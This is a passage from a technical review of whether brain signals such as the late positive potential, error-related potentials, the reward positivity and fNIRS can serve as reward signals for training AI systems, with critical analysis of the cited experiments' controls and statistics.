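The remaining candidates are differences in voltage during the first 800 ms, mostly towards the front of the head. Psychologists have looked for such effects for decades, with mixed results. *The Time Course of the Influence of Valence and Arousal* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2012) cites some studies in which early responses were larger for negative pictures, some in which they were larger for positive ones, and some that found no difference.

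Their own experiment may help explain the disagreement. Twenty-one people saw emotional pictures of four types, 15 of each, inside coloured frames. They pressed a key to report the frame's colour, so they had no reason to judge the pictures. The table gives the peak frontal voltage between 100 and 200 ms, in microvolts.

| | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| High arousal | 6.14 | 8.40 |
| Low arousal | 7.95 | 5.81 |

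A higher voltage went with unpleasantness among exciting pictures but with pleasantness among calm ones. Feng and colleagues had predicted this from the positivity offset, a stronger response to good things when arousal is low, and the negativity bias, a stronger response to bad things when arousal is high. The parietal P3, from 300 to 400 ms, showed the same reversal. A designer would need to know how arousing a picture was before using either voltage to judge whether it was pleasant. The LPP can't reliably show this, because it also varies with significance and attention.

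The N2, a negative dip between 200 and 300 ms, did better. It was deeper for unpleasant pictures than for pleasant ones at both levels of arousal (−6.55 against −5.84 microvolts for exciting pictures, and −7.31 against −6.33 for calm ones). In closer tests, however, the difference was reliable only for calm pictures on the right side of the head.

Revers and colleagues found a difference with the same sign. From 188 to 396 ms, voltages were higher for pleasant pictures than for unpleasant ones (p = 0.019), most clearly over the centre of the head. From 330 to 400 ms, however, voltages were highest for pleasant pictures, lower for unpleasant ones and lowest for neutral ones, so a reward based on this voltage would score a photograph of an accident above one of an umbrella. The pleasant photographs were also brighter on average, although the researchers doubt that brightness affects this part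 of the response.

Research on products gives the N2 some further support. Li and colleagues cite studies in which disliked products produced a deeper dip, as unpleasant photographs did. But they cite another experiment in which the dip reflected preference only when people could compare similar products, not when they judged one alone. Li and colleagues saw no clear effect in their own data, where people judged items one at a time.

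Xu and colleagues found that a slightly later response, the frontal slow wave, varied with valence. It was more positive for pleasant pictures than for unpleasant ones from 350 to 800 ms (p = 0.004), and arousal had no detectable effect on it (p = 0.85), whereas the LPP in the same experiment varied with arousal. A designer would want this separation, with strength measured at one place on the scalp and direction at another. Xu and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Koenig and Mecklinger, in which pleasant pictures produced a more positive frontal wave than either unpleasant or neutral ones.

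The wave may reflect memory more than liking. Xu and colleagues attribute it to people thinking more elaborately about pleasant pictures, and they note that pictures people later remember also produce a larger frontal wave than pictures they forget. An image that made someone think hard might therefore be mistaken for one they enjoyed. Xu and colleagues' analysis also left out neutral pictures, so it can't show whether unpleasant pictures produce a smaller wave than neutral ones. In Revers and colleagues' much larger sample, pleasant pictures stopped producing a larger response than unpleasant ones at 396 ms, although that analysis covered the whole scalp.

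The best-replicated of these features is a more positive voltage for pleasant pictures, starting at around 200 ms towards the front and centre of the head. Several laboratories have found it with the same sign, but Revers, Feng and Xu and their colleagues all used photographs from one standard collection, the International Affective Picture System, so their agreement is weak evidence about other material. No feature has yet kept the same sign across both laboratories and materials.

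A fair test would fix the time window and electrodes in advance, then show the same people erotica, injuries, attractive and unattractive faces, food and neutral objects. If the voltage for neutral things fell between the voltages for liked and disliked things with every kind of material, it could supply the direction without labels. Until someone finds such a feature, a designer would have to check the sign against people's own ratings for each new kind of material. Once the designer has those ratings, it may be simpler to use them to train a decoder on the EEG.

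## Training a decoder on labelled examples

A designer who has people's ratings can train a decoder to predict them from the voltage at every electrode over a second or two. The decoder learns whatever pattern works best, so the designer doesn't need to find a single EEG component that differs between liked and disliked things, or describe the pattern in advance as a hand-built formula requires.

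A decoder trained on labelled examples can't determine the direction of a preference from LPP amplitudes alone. If a decoder given the whole EEG can, it must be using other information in the recording or information from outside it.

The LPP could still help, though, if the decoder can also see the picture. Suppose it has learned from the labels that people mostly like puppies and dislike wounds. It can then count a large LPP in favour of a puppy and against a wound. If the picture alone gives a probability q that the viewer likes it, and the LPP indicates that it is d points from neutral, the best estimate of its valence is

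(2q − 1) × d

For a picture of a puppy with q = 0.95 and d = 3, the estimate is 2.7. For a picture that half of viewers like and half dislike, the estimate is zero whatever the LPP. The LPP would therefore add most to the estimate when it was already obvious whether viewers liked or disliked the picture.

### Predicting sentiment from readers' EEG

Harada and Oseki first train a decoder on pairs of texts in which one text is already labelled as better. For each word, the decoder receives a list of numbers describing the reader's EEG, joined to a language model's representation of the word. It gives the whole text a single score and is trained with the same pairwise loss as an ordinary reward model. The decoder then scores new pairs of texts that people have read, and the higher-scoring text in each pair becomes the "chosen" one. Finally, they use DPO to train a language model on these inferred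 choices.

The EEG came from an existing dataset in which 12 people read 400 sentences from film reviews and tried to work out the sentiment of each. They did not compare sentences or report which they preferred. The sentiment labels came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which classed 140 of the sentences as positive, 137 as neutral and 123 as negative. Harada and Oseki paired each positive sentence with neutral or negative ones and treated the positive one as preferred. The preference label could therefore be wrong for a reader who liked the neutral or negative sentence more.

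The decoder was built from two versions of the language model Llama 3 and tested on sentences it had not trained on. The table shows how often it picked the positive sentence.

| Decoder's input | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% | 77.4% |

EEG added 3.6 percentage points to the first model and 2.5 to the second. The first model scored 7.5 points higher with EEG than with noise, but more than half of that difference exists because the noise made the text decoder worse.

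The EEG features did better than noise, so they contained useful information, but that information may not have been about the reader's feelings. The features cover the time that the reader's eyes rested on each word, so they may partly reflect eye movements or how hard the word was to read. Harada and Oseki cite earlier work in which eye-tracking improved sentiment analysis. The useful information is less likely to have come from an LPP to the word itself, because a reader's eyes usually move on before an LPP would begin.

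Since the decoder also received the text as input, one check is to give it only the EEG. If it still picked the positive sentence more than half the time, the recordings would contain some information related to sentiment. But that information might only reflect salience, because no neutral sentence was paired with a negative one.

The test used 3,640 pairs. From the numbers of sentences of each kind, about 1,918 must have been positive against neutral and 1,722 positive against negative. If positive and negative sentences are equally salient, a perfect measure of salience that carries no direction would get all the positive–neutral pairs right and half the positive–negative pairs, for an overall accuracy of 76 per cent. A separate score for the positive–negative pairs, where salience alone gives 50 per cent, is therefore needed to show whether the EEG-only decoder detects direction. The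 3.6 points that EEG added to the text need the same check, because they could all have come from telling positive sentences from neutral ones.

Harada and Oseki then trained a small language model, GPT-2-large, to write film reviews. They compared feedback from the decoder with EEG, the text-only decoder and human sentiment ratings, using the same 506 pairs for each. The model trained with EEG wrote more positive reviews than the untrained one. For example, its response to a prompt about whether we really need a 77-minute film was "Absolutely!" It matched or slightly beat the models trained on the other two sources.

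But the text-only decoder produced a similar model, so it isn't clear that the EEG improved the result. The researchers also used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge from the text which reviews were more positive. The EEG was supposed to provide that same judgement.

### When the content already determines the label

Information theory gives a limit on what EEG can add. Let Y be the label, C the content (the text or picture) and E the EEG. The entropy H(Y | C) measures how uncertain the label remains for someone who knows the content and has learned everything it can reveal. Knowing the EEG as well reduces this uncertainty by

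I(Y; E | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, E)

This conditional mutual information is also the most that adding EEG can reduce the average loss of a decoder that already makes the best use of the content. It can be zero even if EEG alone predicts the label well, because all the useful information in the EEG might be about the content.

Each sentence in Harada and Oseki's data has the same label for every reader. The text therefore determines the label, so H(Y | C) is zero and the EEG could add nothing to a good enough text model. The text-only decoder, trained on a few hundred sentences, scored 79 per cent, so it was not good enough. Harada and Oseki caution that the method may not work as well with larger models.

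Personal taste, by contrast, depends on the viewer as well as the picture. If half of viewers like a picture, the picture alone leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether a particular viewer likes it. A decoder that used EEG to guess correctly 80 per cent of the time would reduce this to about 0.72 bits. A fair test of EEG therefore needs each participant's own labels for things that participants disagree about.

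### Satisfaction with generated images

Zhang and colleagues collected labels from the people whose EEG they recorded. Each of their ten participants judged 130 generated images. The prompts tested things that image generators often get wrong, such as counting objects, placing them correctly and rendering text, as well as more subjective qualities. Participants read the prompt for five seconds, saw it with the image for three, and then pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied".

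Participants then judged the same image again, and the researchers dropped any trial where the two answers differed. This made the labels more reliable but removed the cases where people were unsure, which a real system would have to handle. The researchers kept at most 50 trials with each answer for each person.

The best decoder was LaBraM, a foundation model (one that developers train on a large amount of varied data and then adapt to particular tasks). It classified 80.7 per cent of trials correctly. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen satisfied trial above a randomly chosen unsatisfied one, was 87.9 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent on both measures.

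How far these figures apply to new images depends on how the researchers split the trials into training and test sets. They report results over several folds and for each participant, but don't specify which trials went into which fold. Each participant saw unique pairs of prompt and image. If the researchers trained and tested a separate decoder for each person, the same image would appear in both sets only if they used the EEG from both judgements of it. If they pooled participants who had seen the same images, the decoder could have been trained on one person's response to an image and tested on another's. Zhang and colleagues note that accuracy is still limited without calibration for each user.

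The paper also doesn't compare the decoder with a model given only the prompt and the image. Many failures, such as the wrong number of ice cubes, were visible to anyone, so a vision-language model could probably have predicted many of the answers without EEG.

### Brain activity, eyes or a frown

The timing of the EEG data suggests that the LPP contributed little to Zhang and colleagues' decoder. They used the EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the button press, rather than from a fixed period after the image appeared. People take different lengths of time to decide, so the LPP would occur at a different time relative to the button press in each trial.

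They also tried a simpler classifier, a support vector machine, on only the frequencies from 8 to 45 cycles per second, which leaves out nearly all of a wave as slow as the LPP. It still scored 77.9 per cent, so it achieved about nine-tenths of the best decoder's improvement over guessing without the LPP.

The location doesn't fit the LPP well either. Removing the electrodes over the front of the head reduced accuracy the most, to 75.9 per cent, and removing the central ones, where the LPP is usually large, reduced it the least.

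Zhang and colleagues attribute the frontal effect to the prefrontal cortex, which helps people evaluate things. But the frontal electrodes are the closest to the eyes and the forehead muscles. Someone might frown at a botched image, or look back and forth to count the coins in one. Muscle activity overlaps with the frequencies that the simpler classifier used, and the researchers describe no preprocessing step for removing it.

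Four extra electrodes recorded eye movements, but the analysis excluded these channels. Training a decoder on them alone would show how well eye movements predict the labels. Sensors on the forehead could allow the same test for frowning. A decoder that relies on frowning may fail for some of the people the system is meant to help, such as someone with ALS who can no longer control those muscles.

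### Did the EEG improve the images?

Zhang and colleagues then used the decoder to decide when to revise an image. If the estimated probability of satisfaction was below one half, a vision-language model looked for defects in the image and rewrote the prompt. The system could do this up to five times. The EEG determined only whether to try again, so the vision-language model had to identify any defects without it.

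Five participants rated the results. With the generator GPT-4o Image, the share of images that satisfied them rose from 65 per cent for the first image to 92 per cent for the final one. With Stable Diffusion XL, an older generator, it rose from 3 to 28 per cent. The researchers compared the final image only with the first, and did not test a system that revised at random or one that always revised five times.

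A rough calculation shows why the missing comparison matters. Suppose rewriting the prompt didn't help, so each new image was as likely to satisfy the viewer as the first. Suppose also the decoder was right 80 per cent of the time for both satisfied and unsatisfied viewers. The EEG would then help only by stopping the process at a good image.

| Generator | First image | Expected from stopping alone | Reported final image |
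|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3% | 10% | 28% |
| GPT-4o Image | 65% | 88% | 92% |

Under these assumptions, random stopping would not change the success rate, so most of the improvement for GPT-4o Image could have come from the EEG. For Stable Diffusion XL, stopping at the right time explains only a small part of the improvement, and the rest probably came from better prompts. Better prompts would also help a system without EEG, so the EEG's contribution could be smaller than it appears in the table for both generators.

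Zhang and colleagues argue that the EEG must have guided the process, because ratings kept rising over the five rounds. But a vision-language model that fixed one defect per round would produce the same steady rise. A control that revised at random, with the same average number of revisions, would help separate the two explanations. A harder test for EEG would use the vision-language model's existing defect check to determine when to stop.

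### Judging pairs of answers

The dataset *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* is closer to how developers usually train reward models. Twenty-one people compared pairs of responses from vision-language models while researchers recorded their EEG. The recordings predicted preferences better than random noise did. They also seemed more informative about human preference labels than about AI-generated labels, which suggests that the EEG reflected more than the general quality of the answers.

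The researchers then combined the EEG with existing reward models, which score the responses based on their content, but the combination did no better than the reward models alone.

The two results are compatible. The comparison with noise tests whether EEG contains any information about preference, while the combination tests whether it contains any that the reward model lacks. The combination's failure isn't conclusive, since the researchers describe it as exploratory, and 21 people may provide too little data to learn how much weight to give the EEG. But only the second test matters to a developer, who will always have the responses. Harada and Oseki's decoder passed a test of this kind, but against a text model that still got about a fifth of the pairs wrong.

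### Decoding valence in new people

All of these decoders learn from labelled examples. They save much less effort if every new user has to provide their own, so researchers have tried to build decoders that work on people whose data was not used in training.

Published accuracies are often high. *Cross-domain EEG-based Emotion Recognition with Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports 88.7 per cent on SEED, a dataset in which 15 people watched film clips chosen to be positive, neutral or negative. The researchers tested the decoder on each person in turn after training it on the others. But the person left out had watched the same clips as everyone else, and each clip had a fixed label. A decoder could therefore get the right answer by recognising which clip the person was watching, without detecting any emotion.

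Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, measured how much this matters for three published decoders. One of their datasets, FACED, has recordings from 123 people, and they used its 24 positive and negative clips. They could identify which clip a new person was watching from the decoders' internal representations 27 to 59 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent by chance.

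They then tested the decoders on new people watching either clips from the training data or new clips. As a control, they repeated the test with decoders trained on scrambled labels, which left no real pattern to learn. The table shows how accurately the decoders told positive from negative.

| Decoder | Familiar clips | New clips | New clips, scrambled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLISA | 71.7% | 60.2% | 61.7% |
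| MSHCL | 76.4% | 74.0% | 58.4% |
| DAEST | 81.8% | 61.0% | 60.1% |

Decoders trained on scrambled labels should be right 50 per cent of the time. They were right about 60 per cent of the time because each method selects its best stage of training by checking the test results, which favours stages that scored well by luck. On new clips, two of the three decoders did no better with real labels than with scrambled ones. DAEST was the most accurate of the three on familiar clips, but its accuracy also fell the most on new ones.

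MSHCL did about 16 points better with real labels, so some information about valence may carry over to new people and new clips. Even this test is imperfect, because all three decoders had already processed EEG from every clip, without emotion labels, earlier in training.

A decoder tested on stimuli from its training data can seem to detect a category when it is only recognising individual stimuli. Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, examined a dataset in which ten people saw 72 images of objects, each 72 times. The researchers sorted the images into categories with no meaningful difference between them, and the decoders could still tell the categories apart when the test used images from the training data. This ability would not help a reward model, which has to score outputs that nobody has seen before.

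Larger models trained on more EEG might do better. In *OmniEEG-Bench*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten EEG foundation models on people they had not trained on. They kept each model fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its output. On SEED, the best model picked the correct emotion out of three 54.3 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. On DEAP, accuracy in telling positive from negative valence ranged from 49.4 to 53.3 per cent, and guessing gives 50 per cent.

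DEAP is the more relevant of the two datasets for preference because its labels come from each viewer's own ratings. Recognising the video also helps a decoder less on DEAP. This may not fully explain the difference in results, because the datasets differ in other ways. When Lu and colleagues trained and tested on different trials from the same people, accuracy on DEAP was still between 50.0 and 53.1 per cent, so unfamiliar people were not the only problem.

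Retraining the whole model might raise these figures. *EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 foundation models on 13 datasets and found that training only a classifier on top was often inadequate. Smaller specialist models trained from scratch remained competitive on many tasks, and larger foundation models weren't necessarily better. Lu and colleagues, however, found that larger models, and those trained on more varied datasets, tended to rank higher. But a high-ranking model can still have low accuracy, as the best result on DEAP shows.

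### How many EEG labels replace one choice

A decoder with low accuracy could still be useful if EEG were cheap enough to collect in bulk. If the decoder gives the right label with probability q and its mistakes are random, each label for a close choice carries about (2q − 1)² as much information as a choice the person makes directly.

| Decoder's accuracy | EEG labels needed to match one direct choice |
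|---|---|
| 80% | about 3 |
| 60% | 25 |
| 53.3% | about 230 |

EEG could be worthwhile for someone who would be looking at the outputs anyway if the decoder were 80 per cent accurate. At 53.3 per cent, it would take hundreds of recordings to match one click. If the decoder's mistakes aren't random, it would take even more, because extra labels repeat the same errors.

Designers might also need fewer labels if they train the decoder on a short, controlled task and reuse it elsewhere. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) applies decoders of mental workload and agreement, trained on controlled tasks, to people talking with an AI. But the same brain response can have a different cause in a new task. For example, surprise might accompany disagreement in a controlled task but delight in a conversation.

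### Isolating the LPP

None of these experiments shows what the LPP itself contributes. To find out, researchers could show people images that divide opinion, time-lock the EEG to each image's appearance, and have every viewer rate every image. They could then train the same kind of decoder several times, adding inputs each time and testing it on new images.

| Decoder's inputs | What an improvement over the previous row would show |
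|---|---|
| The image and other people's ratings of the training images | (starting point) |
| Plus eye movements and facial muscle activity | Cheaper measurements of the viewer help |
| Plus LPP amplitude | The LPP adds something of its own |
| Plus the rest of the EEG | Other brain responses add something |

The second row matters because signals from cheaper devices have already shown some success. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze while 59 online workers read chatbot answers. Adding these signals raised the accuracy of a text-based reward model from 55 to 64 per cent. The text-only accuracy was low, so a stronger reward model might benefit less. But most computer users already have a mouse and a webcam, so EEG would have to add information that these devices don't provide.

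The researchers should also test the full decoder with the LPP removed. They could estimate how the voltage at each electrode and moment varies with LPP amplitude, and subtract that part from every trial. If accuracy stayed the same, the decoder would not need the LPP. Dropping a few electrodes wouldn't remove the LPP, because it spreads over much of the scalp, and filtering out slow changes would remove other responses too.

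Another control would replace each viewer's EEG with that of someone else who saw the same image. The swapped recording would still contain whatever EEG reveals about the image, but not the viewer's own reaction. If the decoder did just as well with the swapped recordings, the EEG would only be providing information about the image, which the decoder already receives as input.

Finally, the researchers would need to score the decoder's accuracy on direction and strength separately. For direction, they could use pairs in which the viewer likes one image and dislikes the other by equal amounts. For strength, they could use pairs in which the viewer likes both images but one more than the other. If LPP amplitude improved accuracy only on the second kind of pair, the decoder would get direction from the labels and the images, and use the LPP only for strength.

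## Using brain signals of error and reward instead

Designers could also replace the LPP with a brain response that mostly follows bad outcomes or one that mostly follows good outcomes. The error-related potential (ErrP) could serve as a penalty for errors a person notices, and the reward positivity could serve as a bonus for outcomes better than expected.

### From a noticed error to a penalty

People produce error-related potentials (ErrPs) when they make a mistake, when a machine misinterprets their command, and when they watch someone or something else make a mistake. The last case is the most useful for training because the person only has to watch. However, ErrPs from watching are harder to decode than the others, according to earlier work cited in *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (Akinola, Wang and colleagues, 2019).

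Turning ErrPs into a reward starts with calibration. A person watches an agent do a task in which the right action is always known, such as taking the shortest path through a maze. Software labels each action as right or wrong, and a decoder learns to tell them apart from the EEG in the second or so after the action. The person then watches the agent try a new task, and the decoder estimates the probability p that they noticed an error after each action. One way to convert this into a reward is

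reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

where α sets the weight of the brain signal. With α = 0.3, an action with p = 0.9 loses 0.12 points and one with p = 0.2 gains 0.09. The learning algorithm then makes the penalised actions less likely.

This decoder also needs labelled examples, but the labels record whether the agent made a mistake, not whether the viewer was pleased. If people respond similarly to mistakes in different tasks, a designer can calibrate the decoder on an easy task and use it on one where nobody has worked out the right actions.

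The response may also indicate how bad a mistake was. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* describes an experiment in which people watched a cursor that was supposed to reach a target. Their brain response was larger when the cursor's movement departed further from what they expected.

### Early experiments

Akinola and colleagues had seven people watch a simulated robot cross a room with obstacles, making one move every 1.5 seconds. After about 20 minutes of calibration, each person watched for another 25 minutes while a small network learned which moves produced error signals in their EEG. The robot then trained without the people watching. At first it followed this network in 80 per cent of its attempts, which got it to the goal often enough to learn from an ordinary reward for arriving. That percentage was gradually reduced to zero.

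This worked with the five people whose decoders were 60 to 67 per cent accurate, but failed with the other two, whose decoders were 56 and 57 per cent accurate. The task was also easy, since the goal never moved and the robot always started within the same 20-centimetre square.

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) tested whether a decoder could transfer between tasks. Five people watched an agent play three simple grid games. When the researchers trained and tested the decoder on the same maze game, its AUROC was 89 per cent. When they trained it on a game about catching a falling egg and tested it on the maze, the AUROC was 81 per cent. Other pairs of games gave values as low as 68 per cent. The sign of the ErrP therefore carried over between games, whereas the sign of the late voltages in Revers and colleagues'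 experiments did not carry over between faces and photographs. But the games looked alike, and all had moves that were clearly right or wrong.

Subtracting a penalty for every detected error made the agent learn faster, but someone had to watch about 2,000 moves. Xu and colleagues reduced this number to about 500 by having people watch a few games in advance and training a reward model on their EEG responses. With this model, the agent learned the maze 2.25 times as fast as it did without EEG.

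The researchers also compared EEG with pressing keys. Online workers watched an agent in a maze and marked its moves as right or wrong. At one move every 1.5 seconds, they correctly marked 74 per cent of the right moves and 53 per cent of the wrong ones. These figures exclude people who responded to fewer than half the moves. The EEG decoders averaged 70 per cent for right moves and 73 per cent for wrong ones. At two moves a second, the workers' figures fell to 56 and 22 per cent. Guessing on every move would give two figures that add up to about 100, so the workers must have missed many moves or answered too late. Online workers may be less attentive than volunteers in a laboratory, but the comparison suggests that EEG could be useful when an agent acts too quickly for people to respond by hand.

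### How decoder errors dilute the reward

Suppose a decoder classifies right and wrong actions correctly with the same probability q, and the agent loses one point whenever the decoder detects an error. On average, the agent then loses 2q − 1 more points for a wrong action than for a right one. The earlier formula, which multiplied direction by strength, shrank the reward by the same factor when the direction was unreliable. The table shows the difference in points for several values of q, and how many times a person would have to watch the same action for the majority of the labels to be right 95 per cent of the time, if the decoder's mistakes are independent.

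| Decoder's accuracy | Average difference in penalty | Viewings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.10 | about 270 |
| 60% | 0.20 | about 65 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 15 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 7 |

Akinola and colleagues collected about 1,000 labels from each person, which would be enough to settle about 15 separate actions at 60 per cent accuracy but only about four at 55 per cent. A network needs fewer labels because it can apply what it learns to similar situations. Small differences in accuracy still matter a great deal near chance, which may be why decoders at 60 per cent worked and those at 57 per cent did not. In their simulations with artificial feedback, 60 per cent accuracy was also enough to speed up learning about as much as a carefully designed reward did.

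False alarms become a bigger problem as the agent improves. If 5 per cent of its actions are wrong and the decoder is 80 per cent accurate, 1,000 actions will produce 40 correct penalties and 190 false ones. The average difference is still 0.6 points, but five out of six penalties are for right actions. Xu and colleagues therefore reduce the weight of the brain signal during training, from 3 at the start to about 1.1 after 80 games and 0.15 after 240.

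More labels can't correct false alarms that keep happening after the same action. A chess program might sacrifice its queen to force a win, and a viewer who didn't see why would probably think it was a blunder every time. If the decoder detects an error after 60 per cent of these winning sacrifices and 50 per cent of ordinary mistakes, the program will learn to prefer the mistakes.

### Training a robot arm

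Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) applied ErrPs to a harder task in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting four other objects. They used existing EEG recordings of 12 people who had watched a real robot make mistakes. For each person, they trained a decoder on the other 11 people's data, so nobody needed individual calibration. Most of the decoders were 70 to 90 per cent accurate.

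The researchers compared three rewards. The sparse reward covered only success and collisions. The dense reward also gave points for staying close to an ideal path. The third combined the sparse reward with the decoded EEG, using 1 − p as the brain signal. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 0 per cent of attempts with the sparse reward, 39 per cent with the combined reward and 54 per cent with the dense reward.

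However, the 12 people never saw this arm. Kim and colleagues replayed old recordings during training and do not explain how they matched each recording to what the arm was doing. If they used the simulator to decide when the arm had made an error, and then played a recording of someone noticing an error, the useful information came from the simulator and the EEG only added noise. If they played the recordings regardless of what the arm did, the EEG couldn't have indicated which actions were wrong, and something else must have caused the improvement. Repeating the experiment with the recordings in random order would show whether the matching mattered. Either way, the result doesn't show that an arm can learn from people's reactions to its own behaviour.

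A follow-up with the same recordings gave weaker results. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, trained the arm for longer and used the formula with 0.5 − p given earlier.

| Weight of brain signal (α) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (no EEG) | 22% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 14% |

The success rates varied by 32 to 45 percentage points around these averages, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. In the first paper, the arm did best with the highest weight the researchers tried, 0.7. In the second, a weight of 0.5 gave worse results than using no EEG.

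The arm also had the fewest collisions on average at a weight of 0.5. The researchers suggest that a strong brain signal made it too cautious. Any reward based only on errors carries this risk because people have little to object to when an arm barely moves, so the task reward has to encourage the agent to act.

### The reward positivity

The reward positivity follows success, so it might seem to solve this problem. Researchers usually produce it with a guessing game in which a person makes a choice and then sees whether they won. About a quarter of a second after the result appears, the voltage is higher for a win than for a loss, and the difference is larger if the win was a surprise.

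Psychologists usually interpret this as a reward prediction error:

prediction error = outcome − expected outcome

On the standard view, the voltage rises when the error is positive and falls when it is negative. Cavanagh and Holroyd argue in *The Reward Positivity Signals a Goal Prediction Error* that the reward positivity responds only to positive errors. They describe it as a separate response on top of the background activity that any feedback produces. *The Reward Positivity*, another version of their argument, attributes the effect of worse-than-expected outcomes to the N2, the negative dip at 200 to 300 ms described earlier.

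They also argue that the outcome in question is reaching a goal, not feeling pleasure. The response follows abstract signals such as a tick or the word "correct", which are not enjoyable in themselves. In Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Distinguishes Instant Treats from Long-Term Triumphs*, Cavanagh gives the example of someone who orders water instead of a fizzy drink because their goal is to be healthy, even though the sugar would be the reward.

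An experiment in *The reward positivity is insensitive to reinforcer devaluation* (Shaffer, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) supports this. Hungry volunteers picked one of three doors on a screen to win a sweet or a savoury snack, and learned which colour of arrow meant they had won each one. They then ate one of the snacks until they could eat no more, and played again. Their average rating of how pleasant that snack was fell from 8.5 to 5.7 out of 10, and their desire for it fell from 8.1 to 2.8. But the arrow for that snack still signalled a win, and in the 31 people with usable EEG, the reward positivity to it did not change reliably compared with the response to the other arrow.

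A null result from 31 people can't rule out a small effect. The second round also left out the pictures of food that had followed the arrows in the first, so people may have thought less about what they were winning. Shaffer and colleagues cite other experiments in which the response was larger for prizes that people preferred, and one in which hunger made it larger for food but not for money. The reward positivity may therefore partly reflect liking, but a designer couldn't assume that it follows changes in what a person wants.

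If the reward positivity mainly reflects goals, its direction depends on what the person is trying to do. Someone testing a chatbot for dangerous answers might produce a reward positivity when the chatbot gives one.

### When good answers are expected

Training on the reward positivity could also favour an unreliable chatbot over a consistently good one, because the signal depends on what people expect. Suppose that people rate a chatbot's answers from 1 to 9, that they come to expect its average quality, and that the reward positivity equals the prediction error when this is positive and zero otherwise. A chatbot whose answers always deserve an 8 never exceeds expectations, so its average reward is zero. If a chatbot's answers deserve an 8 half the time and a 2 the other half, people come to expect a 5. Its good answers beat this by 3 points and its bad ones count as zero, so its average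 reward is 1.5.

If the standard view is right and negative errors lower the voltage, the bad answers cancel out the good ones and both chatbots average zero. The signal would then no longer favour the unreliable chatbot, but it wouldn't favour the reliable one either.

The response does fade in this way. *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues* reports that as people learned which stimuli predicted a reward, their response to the feedback shrank and a response to the predictive stimuli appeared. Someone who trusts a chatbot might similarly respond more to its name at the top of the page than to its answer.

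Comparing pairs of answers would help because the person's expectation cancels out. If a person expects a 5 before reading either answer, answers that deserve an 8 and a 6 produce errors of 3 and 1, which differ by the same 2 points as the answers' quality. But if Cavanagh and Holroyd are right, answers that deserve a 4 and a 2 both produce a signal of zero, so the signal can't show which is worse. The first answer may also change what the person expects from the second, so the designer would have to vary the order.

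The size of the response also differs between people. Neuroscience News reports that it is smaller in people with depression. *Lesions of anterior cingulate cortex disrupt an electrophysiological signature of goal completion*, a study of 68 stroke patients, found that damage to one part of the frontal cortex weakened the response. A reward model that pooled raw amplitudes would give these people's successes less weight.

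### Measuring blood flow instead

Like EEG, functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) can also be used to detect whether someone thinks an agent is doing well. It shines infrared light through the forehead to measure changes in blood flow and oxygen in the brain. It tolerates movement better than EEG, but blood flow takes five to seven seconds to respond.

In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), Santaniello, Russell and colleagues used fNIRS to record brain activity from 25 people during three simulated tasks: moving a block with a robot arm, landing a spacecraft and steering a bird between pipes. People controlled the agent in some sessions, and in others they watched it act well until it began to act badly at a random moment. The researchers trained classifiers to predict how well the agent was acting from a few seconds of data.

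The classifier's reported average F1 score was 67 per cent for telling good behaviour from bad, where guessing would give 50 per cent, and 46 per cent for telling apart good, poor and worst-case behaviour, where guessing would give 33 per cent. The F1 score combines how many of a category's cases the classifier finds with how often it is right when it chooses that category.

These scores come from people whose other data was in the training set. The windows of data were five to seven seconds long and started one or two seconds apart, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data. If the researchers assigned windows to the training and test sets at random, this overlap would have inflated the scores. On new people, the two-way scores were between 44 and 54 per cent, which is about chance. Adding a fifth of each new person's data to the training set raised them only to between 52 and 57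 per cent.

Santaniello and colleagues have not yet used these predictions to train an agent. The delay in the fNIRS signal would make it hard to tell which action a person was responding to. An agent that acts every 1.5 seconds, like the robot in Akinola and colleagues' experiment, would make three or four more moves before the signal changed. fNIRS may be more useful for evaluating a whole attempt than a single move.

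### Where these signals fit

ErrPs are best suited to tasks in which an agent acts in separate steps towards a goal the viewer understands. The designer then knows when to look for the response and what it means. In these tasks an ErrP is a better reward than an LPP, because a large LPP could mean the viewer was either impressed or horrified.

Zhuang and colleagues, who trained a simulated car on predicted P3 responses, object that ErrPs require live EEG and come only after the error. The first objection doesn't apply to every system, since Akinola and Xu and their colleagues needed people to watch only a sample of the agent's behaviour. The second is harder to avoid, because an agent has to make mistakes in front of someone before it can learn from them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road.

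ErrPs are less useful where nothing counts as an error. Someone choosing between two pleasant landscapes may strongly prefer one without thinking the other is a mistake. Neither picture would produce an ErrP, so the reward would be the same for both.

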